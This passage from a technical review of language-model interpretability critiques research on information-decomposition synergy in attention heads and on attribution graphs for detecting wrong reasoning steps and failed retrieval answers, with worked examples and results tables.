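Some evidence counts against a simple effect of position. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which removing middle layers did little harm, and argue that those studies used tasks that require little integration of information. If middle layers are often dispensable, a head's position in them would not by itself predict severe damage. A direct test would replace each synergistic head with a less synergistic one from the same layer and repeat all three experiments. If the differences disappeared, synergy would be useful for finding important layers but not for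 choosing heads within them.

### What the signal leaves out

Measuring only the length of a head's output discards its direction. The vectors (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−3, −4) all have length 5, so a head could pass on completely different information at every token while the length stays constant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the length is a simplification. Their measure of synergy describes how the lengths of two heads' outputs change over time, which may have little to do with how later layers combine the information from the two heads.

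Analysing heads in pairs also cannot detect synergy among three or more. Suppose a target is 1 when an odd number of three independent fair bits are 1. Any two of the bits carry no information about the target, so a pairwise analysis would find no synergy, even though all three together determine it completely.

It is also unclear which definition of redundancy the study used. Its methods section gives Williams and Beer's formula, but Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, say that it used the minimum rule. The minimum rule seems more likely, because Rosas is an author of both papers and because Williams and Beer's formula sums over separate values of the target, while the lengths are continuous. Liardi and colleagues note that the minimum rule agrees with three other definitions, including Bertschinger's, when there are two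 sources and the target is a single number, all with bell-curve distributions. That agreement may not hold here, because the target is the future of two heads.

With such a target, the minimum rule can assign synergy to two unrelated heads. Suppose each head's signal is a fair bit that stays the same from one token to the next, and the two bits are independent. The joint future of the two heads is then a copy of two independent bits, which is the case Harder and colleagues objected to. Liardi and colleagues describe the same situation with two time series that each persist but are barely correlated, and say one would expect mostly unique information.

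The minimum rule extends naturally to integrated information decomposition. The part that is redundant at both tokens becomes the smallest mutual information between either head's present and either head's future, which is zero in this example. Solving for the other parts gives 2 bits of information that is synergistic at both tokens. This is everything that the present reveals about the future. Eight of the remaining parts are +1 or −1 bit and cancel out. (This is a calculation from the definitions, not a finding of any of these papers.)

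Two unrelated heads with steady signals would therefore get high synergy and no redundancy. Middle-layer heads might rank highly in part because their output lengths change slowly and have little in common with those of other heads. A simple control would pair one head's signal on one prompt with another head's signal on a different prompt. Each signal would be as steady as before, but the two would no longer be related, so any remaining synergy would not come from the heads working together.

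### Synergy as a test of emergence

Riedl and Rosas use the synergistic core as one of three examples to argue that information decomposition can make claims of emergence precise. Researchers often describe a language model, a team of AI agents or a person working with an AI as more than the sum of its parts, and Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims are too vague to compare or dispute. Under their criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

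One of their tests applies to any quantity V that summarises the whole system:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V later)

The sum runs over the parts Xₖ, and a positive value indicates emergence. Suppose V is the exclusive-or of two bits that keep changing at random in ways that leave V the same. V gives 1 bit of information about its own future and neither part alone gives any, so Ψ is 1. If instead ten parts each hold a copy of a lasting bit V, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9, because the test subtracts the same information ten times. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat negative values as inconclusive.

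Another test checks whether pairs of parts carry synergistic information about their joint future. With the minimum rule, the two unrelated bits that never change pass this test with 1 bit of synergy, although nothing about them is emergent. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources. They recommend trying a second definition and checking the method on cases with known answers.

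They also concede that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which target to use or how far ahead to look. The full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources, and the pairwise results on attention heads miss higher-order synergy. Synergy is what remains after subtracting other large estimates, so errors accumulate, and estimates need to be compared with data in which the interaction is absent. They write that correlational decomposition alone does not justify a causal interpretation, but they call the synergistic core causally necessary based on the ablations, which did not control for layer.

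The amount of synergy depends on the definition even in their worked example, where the target is 1 only if two independent fair bits are both 1. There they define synergy as the most information a variable can carry about the target while carrying none about either source, and get 0.31 bits. The minimum rule, which they use elsewhere in the paper, would give 0.5 bits.

Synergy may also be a poor predictor by itself. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten AI agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden total, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's success, but groups with both did better.

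### Images, questions and reasoning steps

The decomposition is easier to interpret when the sources and the target have a clear meaning. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The sources are the image and the text, and the target is the model's answer, correct or not. They used Bertschinger's definition of the decomposition and estimated what each source contributes alone by replacing the other with random noise.

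The table shows rank correlations across models. The last column is the correlation between synergy and the accuracy a model loses without the image.

| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | S − R and accuracy | Synergy and loss without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general questions) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| POPE (objects that may not be there) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot (errors in perception) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
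| PMC-VQA (medicine) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

On the first two benchmarks, models with more synergy were clearly more accurate. But S − R, which does not depend on the definition of redundancy, predicted accuracy about as well as synergy did on three benchmarks and better on the fourth. The decomposition therefore did little to improve predictions of accuracy.

The last column is weaker support than it seems. Synergy is high when a model gives definite answers with both sources but not with either one alone. Such a model is bound to do worse without the image, so the test partly measures the same thing as synergy. Xiu and colleagues describe the decomposition as correlational.

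They also tracked synergy across layers and during training. It usually rose in the middle-to-late layers and jumped in the last one, whereas the study of attention heads found the last layers among the most redundant. These findings do not conflict, because the attention-head study measures how the lengths of heads' outputs predict their own future values, not information about the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low while training aligned images with text, and increased when the model learned to follow instructions about images.

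Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, look for repetition in written reasoning. The sources are the current step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. They count the current step as repetitive if the redundancy exceeds both the synergy and that step's unique information by a chosen factor.

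One piece of reasoning gives only one sample, so another language model writes up to 50 versions of each problem and solution with different numbers. Halder and colleagues convert the steps and answers into vectors, sort each kind into 10 clusters and estimate the information from the clusters, again with Bertschinger's definition. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of clusters, so 50 samples leave most empty. The number of clusters also affects the result. In one example, synergy rose from 0.12 with 10 clusters to 0.34 with 20, although the largest of the four parts remained the same.

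On a benchmark where annotators had marked redundant steps, the method judged 61.9% of the steps correctly. A measure of how much information each step adds about the answer scored 48.4%, and a measure of similarity between steps scored 51.6%.

The number of repetitive steps correlated with the length of the reasoning, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.95 for three models on school-level word problems. Part of this correlation is expected, because longer reasoning usually has more steps that could count as repetitive. Halder and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on solutions with different amounts of repetition. Training on less repetitive solutions led to shorter reasoning at similar accuracy, but choosing the shorter of two solutions might have worked equally well.

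## Attribution graphs and errors in reasoning

Most of the graphs discussed so far describe a model over a whole text or dataset. An attribution graph describes a single prediction, so it is the graph best suited to studying what caused a particular decision. Its edges estimate how much one internal feature contributed to the next. Researchers have used attribution graphs to study mistakes in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes before its answer.

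Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to recognise wrong reasoning steps from statistics of their attribution graphs. The classifier did better than every other method they tried, but the connections between features added little to its accuracy, and it rarely worked on tasks missing from its training data.

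### From a model to a graph

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, or MLP block, which processes each token separately. The neurons of an MLP block work poorly as graph nodes because many are active at once and many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore replace each block with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to compute the block's output from the block's input while keeping only a few of its own features active. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns to reproduce its own input. The transcoders of Zhao and colleagues take in 4,096 numbers per token and have 131,072 features, but use only the 128 most active for each token.

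Researchers at Anthropic published the full method, circuit tracing, in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Run the text through the model with the transcoders in place, and record which features are active at each token.
2. Hold the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at their values from this run. As Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, explain, this makes the rest of the computation linear in the features, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct contribution to later ones.
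3. Start from the logits of the likeliest next tokens and work out which features contributed to them directly. Then do the same for those features, and continue back to the input tokens.
4. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Zhao and colleagues keep enough to account for about 80% of the total.

### Adding up influence over paths

Pruning requires each node's total influence, including the part that reaches the output through other nodes. Suppose a graph has an input token T, an early feature F, a later feature G and an output O. The table gives the share of each node's input that comes directly from each earlier node:

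| Node | From T | From F | From G |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | | |
| G | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| O | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

F directly supplies only 20% of the output, but it also supplies 60% of G, which supplies 70% of the output. The path through G adds 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so F's total influence is 0.62, almost as much as G's 0.7. The four paths from T to the output add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.28 + 0.42 = 1, as they should when T is the only source.

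A real graph has far too many paths to list. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use a formula that adds them all up at once:

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

A is the table of edge weights written as a matrix, and I is the identity matrix. A gives the contributions of one-step paths, A² those of two-step paths, and so on. In the example, paths from T with one, two and three steps contribute 0.1, 0.48 and 0.42. Walker and Ewetz use the tokens of the prompt and the answer as nodes, but the sum works for any graph without cycles. Following the indirect paths made explanations more faithful than those from methods that count only the prompt's direct influence on each part of the answer, with average gains of up to 40%.

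Shares of attribution can be multiplied along a path, unlike the amounts of mutual information in Neural Information Flow, but negative contributions are harder to handle. Walker and Ewetz set them to zero because contributions with mixed signs can cancel out or make the totals unstable. As a result, a feature that contributes +3 by one path and −3 by another appears to strongly support the output, although its net effect is zero. A graph without negative edges also can't show that an instruction such as "do not use commas" made a comma less likely.

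### What the replacement model misses

Because the method holds attention weights fixed, the graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Suppose a model has to add the second 7 in an expression but uses the first one instead, because an attention head attended to the wrong position. The graph will contain a path from the first 7 but won't show how the head's attention weights were computed, which is where the mistake happened.

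Transcoders also reproduce the MLP blocks only approximately. The graph has "error" nodes for the part they fail to reproduce, and these nodes influence the output but have no interpretation. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the original model wrote the solutions, but the graphs came from the replacement model. They show that the transcoders' training loss levelled off, but don't report how often the two models predict the same next token. If the replacement model would not have made the same mistake, its graph may be a poor guide to why the original model made it.

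### Finding wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve three kinds of problem: Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They split each solution into steps and labelled each step as correct or incorrect. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, they kept a label only if a larger language model and an automatic check agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They discarded all steps after the first error in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation with a wrong number counts as correct.

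For each step, they built the attribution graph at the step's last token and summarised it as a list of statistics. They then trained a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong. The table gives the classifier's AUROC as a percentage. This is the chance that it scores a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, and guessing would give 50.

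| Dataset | Steps | Wrong steps | Graph classifier | Best baseline | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

Despite its high AUROC of 92.5, the classifier would raise mostly false alarms because errors are rare. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them, the classifier would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would contain an error.

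The Boolean result is the least certain. Only about 250 steps (0.2%) were wrong, and about 50 of those were in the test set, so the AUROC could easily be off by 8 points in either direction. The score also depended heavily on the type of classifier. A random forest given the same statistics reached only 61.7 on the Boolean task, although it did slightly better than gradient boosting on the other two tasks.

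The baselines were also weak. The output-based baselines used the model's probabilities at the last token of each step, but a model that multiplies when it should add has usually made that mistake well before then. Probes trained on the average hidden state of a step scored between 53 and 56, barely above chance. *COMPASS* found that many attention heads carry information about whether an answer is correct, so these probes may have failed because Zhao and colleagues averaged the states or because they trained on so few errors. The comparison shows that the graph statistics contain a usable signal, but it doesn't show that simpler summaries of the activations lack it.

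### What the graph's structure adds

The statistics include the probability of the likeliest next token and the entropy of the output, which are ordinary measures of confidence and need no graph. To find out what each group of statistics contributed, Zhao and colleagues removed one group at a time and retrained the classifier on the arithmetic dataset:

| Group removed | Examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
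| None | | 92.5 |
| Global | Number of active features, top-token probability, output entropy | 89.6 |
| Node | Activation strengths, influence scores, active features per layer | 88.3 |
| Topological | Edge weights, density, degree, betweenness, path lengths | 90.9 |

Confidence does not explain the result, since the classifier still reached 89.6 without the global group. Top-token probability and entropy scored only 61.9 and 60.0 by themselves.

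The topological group describes the graph's structure through features such as density, centrality and path length, and removing it lowered the classifier's accuracy by just 1.6 points. Zhao and colleagues had expected one of these features, the shortest path from the prompt to the output, to be an especially strong sign of error. The small drop may understate what structure could achieve alone, because the groups overlap. For example, the number of nodes already gives some idea of the density, and the influence scores in the node group also depend on the edges.

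Betweenness counts only the shortest paths, which may make it a poor choice here. In the four-node example, if an edge's length is one divided by its weight, the shortest path from T to O runs through G and bypasses F. F then has a betweenness of zero, although 62% of the influence on the output passes through it.

The classifier may also partly detect the type of step. Besides calculations, solutions contain introductions and restatements, which are almost never wrong. For GSM8K, the labelling instructions required the larger model to mark these as correct. Zhao and colleagues plotted the statistics in two dimensions and found that wrong steps lay within the range of correct ones, while another region contained only correct steps. They interpret this region as one that only sound computations can reach, but it could equally contain the steps with nothing to compute. Testing the classifier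 only on steps that include a calculation would distinguish the two explanations.

Problem length is a smaller concern. Llama got 95% of arithmetic expressions with three operators right but only 53% of those with ten, so a classifier could detect errors fairly well from length alone. But the graph classifier kept its advantage when Zhao and colleagues tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately.

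They also built graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being checked. The AUROC fell from 75.9 to 68.7 on the Boolean task and from 92.5 to 86.0 on arithmetic, but was practically unchanged at 70.3 on the word problems in GSM8K. The graph's statistics therefore predict errors on word problems about as well before the model writes the faulty step. This would be useful for forecasting, but it suggests that the signal comes more from the difficulty of what comes next, or from the model's plan for the next step, than from a trace of the faulty calculation.

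### Transfer between tasks

If wrong steps had a common structure, a classifier trained on one task should work on the others. It mostly did not:

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, beat the baseline. Two scored below 50, so the classifier tended to give correct steps higher error scores than wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks have different computational patterns. That may be true, but the results would look the same if the classifier had learned features of each task's format, such as which kinds of line tend to contain mistakes. Either way, using the method on a new task would require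 labelled errors from that task.

### Two corrected errors

Zhao and colleagues also intervened on individual features. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a highly active feature in the last layer that Zhao and colleagues associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

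The second error was the reverse of the first. For −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model reached 41 and then computed −1 − 41 = −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave the correct answer, −41.

The paper reports only these two interventions and gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. They are still evidence about cause, because changing one feature changed one decision in the replacement model. They do not establish that the feature was faulty. Suppressing a multiplication feature should make a model less likely to multiply whether or not multiplying is a mistake, and Zhao and colleagues report no test on steps that were already correct. Choosing the interventions also required knowing the right answer, since one error needed less multiplication and the other needed more. Zhao and colleagues chose the features for their meaning, so the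 interventions do not test whether density, centrality or any other graph statistic helps cause errors.

### Graphs of failed retrieval

Guo and colleagues looked for structural signs of error in a different setting, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. Models often answer wrongly even when the passages contain the answer. The researchers used three sets of questions that require combining several passages (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) and collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama 3 8B for each. They built a graph for each answer, merged all the features at each token into one node, and compared six metrics:

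| Metric | Meaning | In correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Longest directed path | Number of steps in the longest chain of influence | Longer |
| Average degree | Edges per node | Higher |
| Density | Share of possible edges that exist | Higher |
| Disconnected triads | Share of three-node groups without any edge | Lower |
| Branching triads | Share of three-node groups in which two nodes point to the third | Higher |
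| Highest PageRank | How far one node dominates the graph | Lower |

The differences went in the same direction in all three datasets, and Guo and colleagues found similar ones in Qwen3 8B. They conclude that correct answers come from deeper, better connected and more evenly distributed processing.

The six metrics overlap, so they don't amount to six separate findings. Average degree equals density multiplied by twice the number of other nodes, so for graphs of the same size the two carry identical information. A denser graph will also normally have fewer disconnected triads. The branching metric, as defined, counts places where information converges, but Guo and colleagues interpret higher values as evidence that information spreads out to several later nodes.

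Answer length could explain part of the pattern. The nodes include the tokens the model has generated, so longer reasoning gives a larger graph, which allows longer paths and tends to lower the highest PageRank. In the two failures Guo and colleagues print in full, the model stopped early, and the corrected answers were longer. Length alone would not easily explain why the graphs of correct answers are denser, because density usually falls as a graph grows. The paper reports no comparison of correct and incorrect answers of similar length.

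They then trained a graph neural network on 500 of the answers from each dataset to predict which of the other 500 were correct. Its accuracy was 11.5% higher on average than that of the language model judging its own answers. But only the graph network was trained on labelled answers, so a fairer comparison would be with a probe or a simple classifier given the same labels and access to the answer's length and probability.

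Guo and colleagues also tested an intervention on 667 MuSiQue questions whose prompts mixed helpful and unhelpful passages. In wrong answers, less influence flowed among the question's words, and more flowed from the question to answer words that matched the retrieved text. They therefore multiplied attention among question tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages in the early layers, and strengthened the link between the question and the generated text in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

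This test is larger than the two arithmetic examples, and it supports the idea that the model relied too heavily on the passages. But it used the same 667 questions in which they had found the pattern. They report no control that reweights attention differently, and no results for each of the three changes alone. They also don't report whether the graphs of the corrected answers became deeper or denser, so the six metrics could still be side effects of a good answer.

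### The right facts and the wrong answer

In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) tested whether a model's wrong answers depend on the wrong evidence. They used a diffusion language model with 355 million parameters, which starts with masked text and fills it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Each prompt listed facts about invented categories, such as "every yerpus is a zumpus", and asked which of two categories an individual belonged to. A chain of two to five facts led to the right option, and the other facts were distractions.

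Aswal and Hudelot used integrated gradients, rather than a transcoder graph, to score how far each token favoured the right option over the wrong one. They then calculated what share of the support for the right option came from facts on the correct chain, and subtracted the share expected by chance. The result was 0.150 for the 286 questions the model answered correctly and 0.138 for the 69 it got wrong. The measure separates the two groups with an AUROC of 52.4, which is not significantly different from guessing. With these sample sizes the uncertainty is about 8 points either way, so a difference as clear as the one Zhao and colleagues found on GSM8K would probably have been visible.

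The measure covers only support for the right option, and in failures any such support came largely from the right facts, although the model chose the other option. This does not establish that the model followed the right reasoning and still failed. A separate comparison found that attributions in failures concentrated on the facts the model cited in its own reasoning. Where those facts differed from the correct chain, neither set had a clear advantage, but only 42 cases were available.

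This result is a warning about how people read attributions, because an explanation can highlight all the relevant facts even when the answer is wrong. It doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who compared the shapes of graphs in much larger models. Aswal and Hudelot treat their results as hypotheses for later interventions to confirm.

### Failures on ordinary benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues say their method takes too much computation to be a practical checker, since it requires a graph for every reasoning step. The solutions they analysed are also short and simple compared with those of models that search and backtrack. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, add that transcoder graphs usually work only for short prompts, need considerable expertise to interpret, and require new transcoders for each model. They therefore used a method that takes less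 computation on benchmark failures, including prompts with more than 10,000 tokens. It takes the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a better alternative, and passes it back through the layers.

The method needs a single token at which the model went wrong and could have recovered. Tan and colleagues found a suitable pair of tokens for 41% of the failures in mathematics but only 17% to 21% in the other three benchmarks. The attributions were informative in many of these cases. For example, a small Qwen3 model used a comma in a travel plan that was supposed to have none. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, though it clearly did in a larger one.

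Many of the failures in mathematics remained unexplained even with a graph. In one, the model correctly began writing 1.0175²⁰ as 1.4, then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The graph was too coarse to trace the calculation because it merged all the numbers in each representation into one node.

Tan and colleagues also tried to sort 23 failures into types by the structure of their graphs. They grouped the failures by how the attribution built up over the layers and by where it came from, but the two groupings agreed no better than chance. Interpreting the graphs also took practice. Before two annotators aligned their criteria, they agreed in 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, on how well the attributions explained a failure. Afterwards they agreed in 88% of cases on the one benchmark they rechecked.

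### From complete accounts to partial ones

Some interpretability researchers have since lowered their aims. Neel Nanda, who co-authored an early paper on transcoders, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explains that the team has turned from reverse-engineering whole models to work it can test on concrete tasks. One of his reasons is a project at Anthropic in which adding a direction to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

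According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers across the field have given up hope of finding one technique that explains everything. Maps of a model's features generally did no better than simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection.

One open problem is the choice of nodes. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams extracted different features from the same model, so a graph built on one set of features may differ from a graph of the same prediction built on another. Somewhat reassuringly, Zhao and colleagues found that training their transcoders further on chat data changed the AUROC by less than 2 points on every task. But this was a mild test, because the retrained transcoders started from the original ones.

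Using the model's own neurons as nodes would avoid the replacement model and its errors. In an October 2026 essay, described in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. With older tools, he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Nanda doubts that anyone can ever guarantee such descriptions are complete, because a neuron with a harmless meaning may do something quite different in combination with others.
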